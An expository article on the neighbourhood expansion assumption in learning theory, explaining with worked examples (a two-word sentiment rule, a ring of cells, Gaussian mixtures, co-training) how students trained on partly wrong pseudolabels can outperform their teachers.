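# The neighbourhood expansion assumption in self-training and weak-to-strong learning

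## Learning from labels that are partly wrong and partly missing

The neighbourhood expansion assumption is a condition on the distribution of data in machine-learning theory. A distribution satisfies it when the close variants of any small set of inputs have proportionally more probability than the set itself. Theorists want such a condition to explain two surprising results that practitioners regularly see. A classifier trained on faulty labels often becomes more accurate than those labels, and it often handles inputs that had no label.

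Self-training normally produces some faulty labels. It is one of the earliest methods for the common case where labelled examples are few and unlabelled ones plentiful. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a loop. A first classifier learns from the labelled examples and predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. Predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold become labels, and the remaining inputs stay unlabelled. A label that comes from a model or a rule instead of from the truth is called a pseudolabel. A new classifier then learns from the true labels and the pseudolabels together, and the loop repeats until no further input clears the threshold. A low threshold lets in more wrong pseudolabels, while a high one leaves more inputs unlabelled and relies heavily on a confidence score that may be biased.

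Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, study a one-round version of self-training, in which an existing classifier (the teacher) supplies the pseudolabels and a new classifier (the student) learns to fit them. The teacher can also be a few hand-written rules, or a language model whose low-confidence answers engineers discard.

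Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the effect its current name for language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned models of the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models and found that the large model was usually more accurate than its supervisor. The small model stood in for humans supervising a future system more capable than they are.

More recent results are stronger. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters that answered 52.6 per cent of multiple-choice test questions correctly. Training on a random selection of the teacher's answers raised the score of the largest student, which had 14 billion parameters, from 79.4 to 86.0 per cent. Training instead on only the answers that a small auxiliary network rated as probably right raised it to 87.1 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent for true labels.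 Because the student was far ahead of its teacher from the start, the relevant figure is its gain of nearly eight points from a teacher that was wrong almost half the time.

### A teacher made of two words

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use an example with about the crudest teacher possible. The task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The teacher labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". If neither word occurs, it gives no label. (In their experiments, where a review may contain both, the more frequent word decides and a tie counts as no label.)

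Here x is a review, y(x) is its true label, ỹ(x) is its pseudolabel and f(x) is the student's prediction. Wei and colleagues write these three functions as G*, G_pl and G. The covered set S contains the reviews the teacher labels, and the uncovered set T contains those on which it abstains. Both sets are split by true class, with i = 1 for positive reviews and i = 0 for negative ones, and the covered parts are split again by whether the pseudolabel is right.

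| | Positive reviews (i = 1) | Negative reviews (i = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pseudolabel | S_1^good: contains "incredible" | S_0^good: contains "horrible" |
| Wrong pseudolabel | S_1^bad: contains "horrible", perhaps in praise of a horrible villain | S_0^bad: contains "incredible", perhaps in "an incredible burden" |
| No pseudolabel | T_1: contains neither word | T_0: contains neither word |

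The teacher's error rate on class i, α_i, is the share of S_i in S_i^bad. Lang and colleagues assume that 0 < α_i < ½. In the IMDb film reviews, the rule covers only about 6 per cent of the texts, and it mislabels roughly a tenth of the covered negative reviews and a third of the covered positive ones.

These sets contain possible reviews, and the probabilities refer to a population of every review that somebody might write, weighted by how likely it is to turn up. A training sample is a finite draw from this population (25,000 texts for IMDb). A sample of that size will contain hardly any pairs of reviews that paraphrase each other, whereas the population contains many. Wei and colleagues therefore assume expansion only for the population, and point out that nobody should expect it of the training set, whose members all lie far apart. Standard generalisation bounds, which limit how far a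 model's error on a sample can stray from its error on the population, then extend the conclusions to finite data.

### Why copying looks like the best a student can do

A student has two error rates on S_i. Its weak error, err(f, ỹ | S_i) = P(f(x) ≠ ỹ(x) | x ∈ S_i), is the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher. Its true error, err(f, y | S_i), is the probability that the student disagrees with the true label. Training can directly lower only the weak error, because the pseudolabels are the only labels available. The engineer wants low true error on both S and T.

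A student that reproduces the teacher's labels exactly has zero weak error, and its true error on S_i is α_i, the same as the teacher's. The training objective doesn't constrain the student's answers on T. Amini and colleagues note that in self-training, pseudolabelling every input in the first round would therefore yield a classifier only as good as the one before. Lang and colleagues describe two ways a student can do better than this. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the teacher on covered inputs, and in coverage expansion, it is accurate on inputs the teacher left unlabelled.

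Unlike ordinary overfitting, copying can get worse with more data, because each additional pseudolabel specifies the teacher's function more closely. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports this for language models trained on 8 to 512 billion tokens of teacher output. Students larger than their teacher beat it only when teacher output was limited; with enough of it, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar result for linear regression, showing that under some conditions the student beats the teacher only if the number of pseudolabels falls in an intermediate range.

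In the review example, a bag-of-words student can copy the weak labels perfectly. This classifier ignores word order, gives each word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the text. With a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative one on "horrible" and zero on everything else, its weak error is zero. Every uncovered review then gets the same total, and so the same label. Lang and colleagues add that a change in the training procedure, such as a penalty on large weights, might produce a different classifier, because other words of praise tend to accompany "incredible" and could share its weight. In their experiment, the bag-of-words student matched the rule's accuracy on the covered reviews and called every uncovered one negative. The same kind of model reached about 85 per cent when trained on true labels, so the student had the capacity to do the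 task but could fit the pseudolabels without learning it.

The student can instead be a linear classifier on vectors from SentenceBERT rather than on word counts. SentenceBERT is a pretrained network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so the student no longer has a feature that directly records whether a particular word is present. A complaint that calls a film an incredible burden has a vector close to those of other complaints, and a linear classifier that labels it positive will tend to label some of them positive too. Lang and colleagues found that this student did well on uncovered reviews and corrected the rule on covered negative ones, though not reliably on covered positive ones.

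The same dependence on pretraining appears at larger scale. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from two families of language models. Early checkpoints failed to beat their weak supervisors, and models began to succeed rather abruptly as pretraining continued.

### Errors that follow a rule

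One might hope that wrong pseudolabels cancel out, as random mistakes do. Suppose that somebody took the true labels of a two-class problem and flipped each one independently with probability ρ < ½. A student that is right about an input disagrees with its noisy label with probability ρ, and a student that is wrong disagrees with probability 1 − ρ. Hence

weak error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true error.

A student's weak error and true error rise and fall together, so the student with the lowest weak error on the population also has the lowest true error. The student has no pattern in the label errors to copy, because no function of the review can predict an independent coin toss.

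The two-word rule, by contrast, is deterministic. It gives the wrong label to every review that calls a film an incredible burden, and the text alone determines which reviews it mislabels. The best predictor of ỹ is therefore the rule itself. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) distinguishes feature-independent noise, which ignores the content of the input, from feature-dependent noise, which correlates with it. Lang and colleagues regard even feature-dependent noise as a poor fit for their setting, since the probability of a wrong label at any given x is either 0 or 1.

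Two experiments by Burns and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. In the first experiment, the teachers used only some of the features and the student had all of them, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly. The student barely improved on its teachers. In the second, they replaced the teachers' pseudolabels with true labels, flipped at random until the accuracy was the same as before, and the student ended up well above the accuracy of its labels. The error rate α_i alone is evidently not enough to predict whether correction will happen. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) likewise reports that classifiers tolerate flips that ignore the input up to a fairly sharp threshold, while flips that depend on the input can do serious damage at much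 lower rates.

### What the weak error guarantees by itself

Without further assumptions, the only general link between the two errors is the triangle inequality. If the student is wrong about a covered input, then either it disagrees with the teacher there or the teacher is wrong there too. Adding the probabilities of the two cases gives

err(f, y | S_i) ≤ err(f, ỹ | S_i) + α_i.

The weak error is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least α_i. The bound therefore cannot show that the student has improved on its teacher, and it is lowest when the student copies the teacher.

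With two classes it is easy to see where the information goes missing. A disagreement with the teacher on an input in S_i^bad corrects a mistake, and a disagreement on an input in S_i^good creates one. If D is the set of inputs on which student and teacher disagree, then

err(f, y | S_i) = α_i + P(D ∩ S_i^good | S_i) − P(D ∩ S_i^bad | S_i),

whereas the weak error is the sum of the same two probabilities. Take 100 covered positive reviews, 30 of them with the wrong pseudolabel, and a student that departs from the teacher on 20. If all 20 are among the 30, the student's true error is 10 per cent. If all 20 are among the other 70, it is 50 per cent, which is the value that the triangle inequality allows for. The weak error is 20 per cent in both cases.

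Earlier theory of learning from hand-written rules did no better. Lang and colleagues applied one such bound to the review example, assuming that the two classes are equally common and that the teacher has the same error rate α and the same coverage on each. The student's true error is then at most P(S) · 4α(1 − α) + P(T). The factor 4α(1 − α) exceeds α whenever α is below ¾, so the bound cannot show that the student corrects the teacher's mistakes, and the second term counts every uncovered review as an error. With 6 per cent coverage and α = 0.2, the bound is about 98 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent error expected from random guessing.

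A useful theorem needs a reason for disagreements to fall mainly on the wrong pseudolabels. That reason has to involve the student as well as the data, since the bag-of-words and SentenceBERT students had the same reviews and the same teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) illustrates this for regression with two situations where the teachers' average squared error is 5. The student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest part of the teachers' error.

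In the expansion theorems for classifiers, a student can correct its teacher's errors because some wrongly labelled inputs have close variants that the teacher labels correctly. Lang and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who did not enjoy a film and found it "an incredible burden" to watch. The teacher's rule labels this review positive, but changing the phrase to "a horrible burden" makes the label negative while barely changing the meaning. A student that gives both versions the same label must either correct the first pseudolabel or contradict the second. Which choice gives the lower weak error over all such reviews depends on how probable the wrongly labelled versions are relative to the correctly labelled ones.

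## What the expansion condition requires

The two versions of the "burden" review link one wrong pseudolabel to a correct one. A theorem about the student's error rate needs many such links, wherever the teacher's mistakes fall. Wei and colleagues obtain them from a condition on the distribution of inputs. The condition depends on which changes to an input the theorist chooses to count as small.

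### From small changes to neighbourhoods

Engineers who train image classifiers routinely use data augmentations, which are transformations such as cropping or a shift in colour that leave the class of a picture alone. Given a collection of augmentations and a small radius r, the transformation set of an input x is

B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − A(x)‖ ≤ r for some augmentation A}.

B(x) contains every point within distance r of some augmented version of x. Without augmentation, it is a ball of radius r around x. Wei and colleagues intend r to be much smaller than the length of a typical input vector, so that each B(x) has very little probability.

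Two inputs are neighbours if their transformation sets overlap:

N(x) = {x′ : B(x) ∩ B(x′) ≠ ∅}.

With plain balls, neighbours are inputs at most 2r apart. Neighbours are defined by overlap because a consistent student must then give them the same label. Let z be a point in both B(x) and B(x′). If the student gives x the same label as everything in B(x), and x′ the same label as everything in B(x′), then f(x) = f(z) = f(x′). Training can encourage consistency within B(x) directly, since one can generate members of B(x) from x. This consistency makes neighbours agree even if z is a distorted image that would never occur naturally.

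The neighbourhood of a set V, written N(V), is the union of the neighbourhoods of its members, and it always contains V. Neighbours can be defined in other ways. For text, Lang and colleagues suggest using the fluent paraphrases of x, or all inputs whose vectors under some pretrained network lie within a fixed distance of that of x. Their theorems require only that the neighbour relation be symmetric.

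Now let P_i be the distribution of inputs whose true class is i. It satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1} for every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a.

The condition uses a minimum because a probability cannot exceed 1. The whole distribution satisfies the condition if every class does. Since N(V) contains V, every distribution satisfies the condition with c = 1, so it restricts the distribution only when c > 1.

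This definition uses no labels other than the true class. V can be any set of inputs up to the size limit a, regardless of how the teacher or student labels them. The proofs apply the inequality to particular sets, such as the inputs that both the teacher and the student mislabel. Those inputs depend on how training turns out and can't be known in advance, so the proofs assume expansion for every small set. However, one poorly connected set is enough to make c too small to be useful, even if the teacher labels it perfectly. Wei and colleagues point out that their theorem on wrong pseudolabels would still hold if expansion were assumed only for subsets of the wrongly labelled inputs.

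The required values of a and c depend on the theorem. For learning classes without labels, Wei and colleagues assume expansion for sets of up to half a class (a = ½), with any c above 1. For learning from pseudolabels, c has to exceed 3, but a can be as low as the teacher's error rate on its worst class, which must be below one third.

### A ring and an island

A small example shows how to find c. Suppose a class consists of 100 cells in a ring, each with 1 per cent of the probability. B(x) extends 8 cells in each direction, so N(x) extends 16.

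For sets of up to 10 per cent of the class, c is determined by the set whose neighbourhood is smallest relative to its own size. A single cell has a neighbourhood of 33 cells. Ten cells spaced evenly around the ring have the whole ring as their neighbourhood, a factor of 10. The factor is lowest when the ten cells are side by side, because their neighbourhoods overlap the most. This arc gains 16 cells at each end, so its neighbourhood has 42 cells and c = 4.2 for a = 0.1.

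If the teacher's mistakes filled such an arc, the 32 surrounding cells would have correct pseudolabels and 3.2 times the probability of the mistakes. In general, if a set expands by a factor c, the neighbours outside it have at least c − 1 times its probability. Scattered mistakes would have a higher ratio of correctly labelled neighbours to mistakes. The condition therefore covers the worst arrangement of the teacher's errors, and a real teacher's errors may do less harm.

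Moving 5 of the cells far from the rest turns 5 per cent of the class into an island. In the review example, the island could be the positive reviews written in Welsh, if the neighbours of a review are its paraphrases in the same language. The island's neighbourhood is the island itself, so c falls from 4.2 to 1 for any a of at least 0.05, although the other 95 per cent of the class is as well connected as before.

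The fall reflects the risk that the teacher mislabels the entire island, leaving no point there with a correctly labelled neighbour. A student can then copy all of the teacher's mistakes on the island and still be perfectly consistent, without contradicting any correct pseudolabel.

Setting *a* below the size of the island raises *c* only gradually. All five island cells are neighbours of one another, so a set of four has a neighbourhood of five, a factor of 1.25. Getting *c* above 3 would require limiting the condition to sets with less than about 1.7 per cent of the class.

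### Two families of distributions that expand

Wei and colleagues prove that certain idealised distributions expand. In their first example, each class is a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in every direction, and B(x) is a ball of radius 1/(2√d). This mixture satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. The neighbourhoods are very small. With d = 10,000, an input typically lies at a distance of about 1 from its class mean, while its neighbours lie within 0.01 of the input.

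Such short steps are enough because the distribution is also narrow along any single direction. Its standard deviation there is 1/√d, exactly the distance that N(x) extends. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, among all sets of a given probability, the one whose neighbourhood gains least is a halfspace, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. Moving the cut outward by 1/√d moves it by one standard deviation. So a set V of probability p satisfies

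P_i(N(V)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The growth factor falls as p rises, and at p = ½ it is still 1.68. The ring happens to give similar values for all but the smallest sets.

| Size of V (share of class) | Least size of N(V), ring | Factor | Least size of N(V), Gaussian | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 33 | 9% | 9.2 |
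| 5% | 37% | 7.4 | 26% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 42% | 4.2 | 39% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 57% | 2.3 | 63% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 84% | 1.7 |

Tripling the radius moves the cut by three standard deviations. A set containing 16 per cent of the class then has a neighbourhood containing nearly 98 per cent of it, and the mixture satisfies (0.16, 6)-expansion, which meets the stricter requirement for learning from pseudolabels.

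The second example is somewhat closer to real images, which don't look like draws from a Gaussian. Each class is the output of a generator Q_i, a function that turns a Gaussian vector z with d coordinates into an input x = Q_i(z) with more coordinates. The generator has to be κ-bi-Lipschitz, meaning it never stretches or shrinks the distance between two points by more than a factor of κ. Two vectors that are neighbours in the Gaussian example are at most 1/√d apart, so their outputs are at most κ/√d apart. If B(x) is a ball of radius κ/(2√d), those outputs are neighbours too. Every set of generated inputs therefore expands at least as much as the corresponding set of Gaussian vectors, and (0.5, 1.5)-expansion carries over.

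The generator can bend a class into a complicated curved surface without destroying expansion, but the neighbourhoods then need a larger radius. This radius stays well below the length of a typical input only if κ is much smaller than the fourth root of d, which is 10 when d = 10,000. The proof does not establish whether a realistic image generator has so small a κ. The example also cannot contain an island, because a bi-Lipschitz function cannot split a connected set of vectors into two distant pieces. Both examples show that expansion is compatible with small neighbourhoods in many dimensions, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given dataset expands.

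### Why the training set does not expand

Two independent draws from the same Gaussian class are typically about 1.41 apart. For d = 10,000, this is 141 times the distance at which they would be neighbours, so a training set of any feasible size contains no neighbouring pairs. For the training set alone, N(V) = V and c = 1, whereas c is at least 1.68 for the population it comes from.

The two facts are compatible because individual inputs are far from each other, while most inputs in a set are close to the set's boundary. For example, if a halfspace contains half of the class, most of those inputs lie within two standard deviations (0.02) of the cut, so moving the cut outward by a short distance adds a large share of the rest of the class. The added inputs are possible inputs, spread over so many directions that a sample almost never contains one next to a given member of V.

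This limits the kind of learner that can benefit from expansion. A method that passes labels from each training input to its nearest neighbours would need the training set itself to be connected, and earlier analyses of such methods required a number of unlabelled inputs that grows exponentially with the dimension. A neural network has a limited set of parameters that determine its output everywhere. If it is consistent around the training inputs by a good margin, generalisation bounds show that it is also consistent around most unseen inputs, which is where expansion applies. The sample sizes in Wei and colleagues' guarantees are polynomial in the network's margin and in its Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast its output can change. For the same reason, testing expansion on images requires images from beyond the training set, so Wei and colleagues search the output of an image generator.

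### Separation, and how wide a neighbourhood to choose

Expansion alone can't tell a student where one class ends and the next begins. If neighbours often belonged to different classes, a consistent student would spread labels across the boundary. The second assumption, separation, limits how often the true label changes within a transformation set:

P(some x′ ∈ B(x) has y(x′) ≠ y(x)) ≤ μ.

In other words, a classifier that always gave the true label would be consistent on all but a share μ of inputs. The definition concerns B(x), but it also limits the links between neighbours from different classes. If x and x′ are two such neighbours, their transformation sets share a point z. The true label of z differs from that of x or x′, so at least one of the two inputs is in the share μ where this classifier is inconsistent.

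Separation is a weaker condition than clustering in the usual sense, where members of a class are closer to each other than to members of other classes. In the Gaussian mixture, separation holds when the means are some constant times √(log d)/√d apart, and μ then shrinks as a power of 1/d. For d = 10,000, the means are about 0.03 times the constant apart, while two members of the same class are about 1.41 apart. An algorithm that groups training inputs by distance would fail on such data. The requirement cannot be relaxed much, because no method can recover the classes when their means are much less than 1/√d apart.

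Both assumptions depend on B, and enlarging B(x) makes expansion easier to satisfy but makes it harder to keep μ small. If B(x) contains only x, no true label changes and μ = 0, but no set expands. If B(x) contains every input, every set expands to the whole class, but μ = 1. Each assumption is therefore trivial to satisfy alone, and a claim about a dataset is informative only if the same B gives both a large c and a small μ.

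The ring illustrates the choice. Suppose the island lies 20 cell-widths from the ring, and a second class lies 22 cell-widths from the ring on the other side. If B extends 8 cells, N extends 16, so the island is isolated and the classes are separate. If B extends 12 cells, N extends 24. The island then has neighbours on the ring, so c rises above 1, but some inputs of the two classes also become neighbours, so μ is no longer zero.

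The same difficulty arises with text. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" links the two versions of the "burden" review, but it also turns "an incredible film" into its opposite. Always allowing the replacement makes μ large, while never allowing it removes the link between the two reviews. Defining neighbours as paraphrases avoids both problems, because whether the replacement is allowed then depends on the rest of the sentence, but this definition requires a reliable way to recognise paraphrases.

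How far it is worth widening the neighbourhoods depends on the theorem. For learning without labels, Wei and colleagues prove that, among classifiers that assign enough inputs to each class, the most consistent one has an error of at most max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ once its classes are matched to the true ones. This bound is 3μ for c = 1.5 and 2μ for c = 2, so widening the neighbourhoods enough to raise c from 1.5 to 2 improves it if μ grows by less than half. Above c = 2 the factor stays at 2, so any further increase in μ loosens the bound.

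They also suggest that expansion may explain why stronger augmentation has improved the representations that networks learn from unlabelled images, because it enlarges the neighbourhoods and so raises c. This explanation is plausible for augmentations that preserve the class, but the same theory predicts that accuracy will suffer when augmentations change it.

### Bottlenecks and the Cheeger constant

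The island is an extreme case of a bottleneck, where a large part of a class has little contact with the rest. Geometers measure bottlenecks with the Cheeger constant, h. As a set grows outward, it gains probability at some rate per unit of distance. Dividing that rate by the probability the set already has gives a ratio, and h is the smallest value of this ratio over all sets with at most half of the total probability. An isolated island gains no probability as it starts to grow, so h = 0.

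A growing set gains probability at a rate of at least h times its current probability, so its growth compounds. If N(V) contains everything within distance r of V, this gives the lower bound that Wei and colleagues cite, c ≥ exp(hr). The compounding lasts only until the set contains half of the class, because h is a minimum over sets up to that size. For the Gaussian class, h is about 0.8√d, so the formula gives a factor of 2.2 when r = 1/√d, but the table above shows 1.7 for a set that already contains half of the class. The bound is therefore best applied to sets whose neighbourhoods still contain less than half of the class.

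The connection is useful because mathematicians have studied the Cheeger constant for other reasons. It bounds how long a random walk takes to explore a distribution, since a walk rarely crosses a bottleneck. Isoperimetric inequalities give its value for many distributions besides Gaussians, including all log-concave ones (those whose density has a concave logarithm). Wei and colleagues extend their first example to log-concave distributions. Small-set expansion, the corresponding notion for graphs, compares a set of nodes with the links that leave it.

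### Exempting very small sets

The multiplicative condition applies to every set below the size a, however tiny, and this is why a small island can reduce c to 1. In their proofs Wei and colleagues use a weaker, additive condition that exempts sets below a threshold q. It concerns only S_i^bad, the inputs of class i with wrong pseudolabels, and requires that

P_i(N(V) \ S_i^bad) > P_i(V) + δ for every V ⊆ S_i^bad with P_i(V) > q.

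The surplus δ is α in the paper's notation. The left-hand side is the probability of the neighbours of V that have correct pseudolabels, and it must exceed the probability of V by more than δ. The multiplicative condition applies only to sets no larger than a, whereas the additive condition applies only to sets larger than q.

In the example of the ring with its detached island, suppose that the teacher mislabels the whole island and an arc of 10 cells on the ring. Multiplicative expansion fails, with c = 1, but the additive condition with q = 0.05 holds for any surplus δ below 0.17. Any set V of wrongly labelled cells with more than 5 per cent of the class must include at least one arc cell, because the island has only five cells. The neighbourhood of a single arc cell contains 33 cells, made up of the 10 mislabelled arc cells and 23 with correct pseudolabels. The least favourable V consists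 of the island and one arc cell, so it has 6 cells, 17 fewer than its 23 correctly labelled neighbours. Each further arc cell added to V adds at least one more correctly labelled neighbour.

A theorem that exempts sets of up to 5 per cent from the expansion condition cannot rule out that the student gets the whole island wrong, so the error bounds include a term for q.

Multiplicative expansion implies the additive kind. Suppose that it holds with factor c for all subsets of S_i^bad, and that c · P_i(S_i^bad) ≤ 1. The neighbourhood of V has probability at least c · P_i(V), and at most P_i(S_i^bad) of this can belong to wrongly labelled inputs. So

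P_i(N(V) \ S_i^bad) ≥ c · P_i(V) − P_i(S_i^bad).

The right-hand side exceeds P_i(V) as soon as P_i(V) > P_i(S_i^bad)/(c − 1). The additive condition then holds with δ = 0 and q = P_i(S_i^bad)/(c − 1), so a larger c leaves fewer mistakes unprotected. For the intact ring with one mislabelled arc of 10 cells, c = 4.2 gives q = 3.1 per cent. Direct counting gives a smaller q, because even a single cell of the arc has 23 correctly labelled neighbours. The conversion loses this information because c is only the worst expansion ratio, which occurs at 10 cells, and smaller sets expand by much more.

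### Origins in co-training

Expansion entered learning theory through co-training, a method for inputs that have two separate descriptions, or views. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced this method for web pages. One view, x₁, is the words on the page, and the other, x₂, is the words in the links that point to it. Each view should be enough to determine the class. From a few labelled pages, a classifier of links may learn that "my advisor" usually points to an academic's home page. It labels such pages for a second classifier, which learns from their text and then labels pages for the first.

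In their experiment, the task was to recognise course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four university computer science departments. With 12 labelled pages, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 11.1 per cent, which fell to 5.0 per cent after co-training on the unlabelled pages. Nearly all of the improvement came from the page-text classifier, whose error rate fell from 12.9 to 6.2 per cent, while the link classifier's barely changed.

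Their proof that co-training works rests on a strong assumption, which is that the two views are independent given the class. Formally,

P(x₁ = u | x₂ = v) = P(x₁ = u | the class of x₂ is that of v),

and the same with the views exchanged. Once one knows that a page belongs to a course, the words in its links reveal nothing further about the words on it. Consider what happens when the classifier of links supplies pseudolabels for the classifier of text. Its mistakes depend on x₂, and within a class x₂ is unrelated to x₁. To the classifier of text they look like independent flips, with one flip rate for each class. The assumption thus turns errors that follow a rule into the harmless random kind.

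Blum and Mitchell doubted that real pages satisfy independence. They note that under independence, only four ways of dividing the pages into two classes make both views always agree: the true division, that division with the class names swapped, and the two trivial divisions that put every page in one class. The unlabelled pages alone would then almost determine the true division.

They also described the data as a graph with a node for each possible x₁ on the left, a node for each possible x₂ on the right, and an edge for each page that can occur. All pages in a connected part of this graph must have the same class. In 2004 Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence by a condition on how well connected such a graph is. Let A₁ be the set of texts that the first classifier confidently calls positive, and A₂ the set of link descriptions that the second does.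 The positive class is ε-expanding if, for all such sets,

P(exactly one of A₁, A₂) ≥ ε · min{P(both), P(neither)}.

Here "both" stands for the pages on which both classifiers are confident, and all probabilities are within the positive class.

Each classifier can learn from the pages on which only the other is confident. Suppose ε is 0.5, both classifiers are confident on 10 per cent of the positive pages, and neither is confident on at least another 10 per cent. The condition then guarantees that exactly one is confident on at least 5 per cent. In the next round, each classifier trains on all the pages on which either was confident, which can raise the share on which both are confident to nearly 15 per cent. Balcan and colleagues show that, if each round of training is accurate enough, this share grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2 per round until it overtakes the share on which neither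 is confident. After that, the share on which they are not both confident at least halves every 8/ε rounds.

If the two views were independent given the label, a single exchange of labels would be enough, because any set of positive pages that one classifier picked out, however small, would be a random sample of the positive class in the other view. Expansion allows much closer dependence. In one example, both views are points in a d-dimensional box, and x₂ is identical to x₁ except that one randomly chosen coordinate has a new value. The distribution is still ε-expanding, with ε of the order of 1/d, but labels spread over multiple rounds because each exchange reaches only points that differ in one coordinate.

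Balcan and colleagues call their condition in some sense necessary. If there is no input on which exactly one classifier is confident, neither classifier can give the other new labels, and co-training stops with part of the class unlabelled. But the definition requires every pair of sets to expand, and a pair that fails to expand does no harm if training never reaches it. Wang and Zhou (2010), in *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient when links join only inputs of the same class. Every unlabelled input must be connected to some labelled input by a path of links, each of which may come from either view.

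Connectedness is a much weaker condition than expansion by a useful factor. If N(x) on the ring extended only one cell each way, the ring would still be connected, but an arc of 50 cells would have a neighbourhood of 52 and c would be 1.04. A label that is certain to be correct can still be passed from neighbour to neighbour on this ring. When some labels are wrong, the correct ones have to outnumber them, which requires a larger factor.

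Balcan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that neither classifier is ever "confident but wrong". Some learners satisfy this assumption. For example, if the positive class is a rectangle, a learner that outputs the smallest rectangle around the positive training examples may miss positive inputs but never includes a negative one. Most classifiers offer no such guarantee. To test co-training without the assumption, Balcan and colleagues simulated it on random graphs in which each cluster of inputs in one view was linked to three in the other, and a small share of links led to the wrong class. Correct positive labels spread exponentially at first. Wrong ones did too, after a delay, and overall accuracy rose to a peak and then declined.

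Practitioners have seen co-training stall or get worse in a similar way. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) explains the stalling by proving that the classifiers' error rates level off after enough rounds. As the two classifiers label more inputs for each other, they come to agree, even on their mistakes, and each one's labels give the other little new information.

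Wei and colleagues' setting resembles co-training if one treats an input and a random neighbour as the two views. These views depend on each other even more strongly than the two descriptions of a web page do, so the analysis cannot assume independence. Their expansion condition is close to that of Balcan and colleagues, but they drop the requirement that confident labels be correct. The student fits all the pseudolabels at once, right and wrong, and a penalty for inconsistency replaces co-training's rounds. Wrong pseudolabels can now mislead the student about inputs that the teacher labelled correctly, so their theorem needs an expansion factor above 3, whereas any ε above zero was enough for co-training.

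## How a consistency penalty corrects wrong pseudolabels

Wei and colleagues analyse a setting where the teacher labels every input, so S_i is the whole of class i and there is no uncovered set. Let α, without a subscript, be the teacher's error rate over all classes.

The student's penalty for inconsistency is

R_B(f) = P(some x′ ∈ B(x) has f(x′) ≠ f(x)).

R_B is the share of inputs for which at least one transformation changes the student's label. A student that gives every input the same label has R_B = 0. The true labelling has R_B(y) ≤ μ, which is the separation condition.

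### What the student minimises

For a distribution with expansion factor c, the student minimises

L(f) = (c + 1)/(c − 1) · err(f, ỹ) + 2c/(c − 1) · R_B(f) − α.

The weak error term keeps the student's labels close to the pseudolabels. Without it, the student could give every input the same label and incur no consistency penalty. The penalty increases when the student copies a wrong pseudolabel that has correctly labelled neighbours, because the student's label then has to change somewhere between them. Subtracting α doesn't affect which student minimises L(f), since α is constant for a fixed teacher, but it makes L(f) an upper bound on the student's true error.

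The ring of 100 cells illustrates the trade-off between the weak error and the consistency penalty. B(x) extends 8 cells in each direction, and the teacher mislabels an arc of 10 cells. The expansion factor is 4.2, so the weak error has a weight of 1.625 and the penalty has a weight of 2.625.

| Student's labels on the ring | Weak error | R_B | L(f) | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 0% | 26% | 58.3% | 10% |
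| Half of the arc corrected (5 adjacent cells left wrong) | 5% | 21% | 53.3% | 5% |
| Correct everywhere | 10% | 0% | 6.25% | 0% |
| The arc's wrong label everywhere | 90% | 0% | 136.3% | 100% |

The copying student is inconsistent on the ten arc cells and on the eight cells to either side. Any student that uses more than one label on the ring is inconsistent on at least 17 cells, so its L(f) is at least 34 per cent. The correct student therefore has the lowest L(f), although its weak error is higher than the copying student's.

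### The guarantee and its break-even point

The theorem makes assumptions about both the teacher and the data. Assumption 4.1 requires that ā, the teacher's error rate on its worst class, is less than 1/3 and that the distribution satisfies (ā, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ > 3. The c in the formulas is min(1/ā, c̄), because a set with probability ā fills the whole class once it has grown by a factor of 1/ā.

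Under this assumption, Wei and colleagues prove that err(f, y) ≤ L(f) for every classifier f, however anyone obtained it (Lemma 4.2). The main result, Theorem 4.3, then takes one more step. The true labelling is itself a candidate. It disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, so its weak error is α, and its penalty is at most μ. The best student f̂ cannot have a higher objective than this candidate, so

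err(f̂, y) ≤ L(f̂) ≤ L(y) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · α + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

At c = 3 the bound equals α + 3μ, so it does not guarantee that the student improves on the teacher, even when the classes are perfectly separated (μ = 0). When c is greater than 3, the student provably beats the teacher if μ is less than (c − 3)α/(2c).

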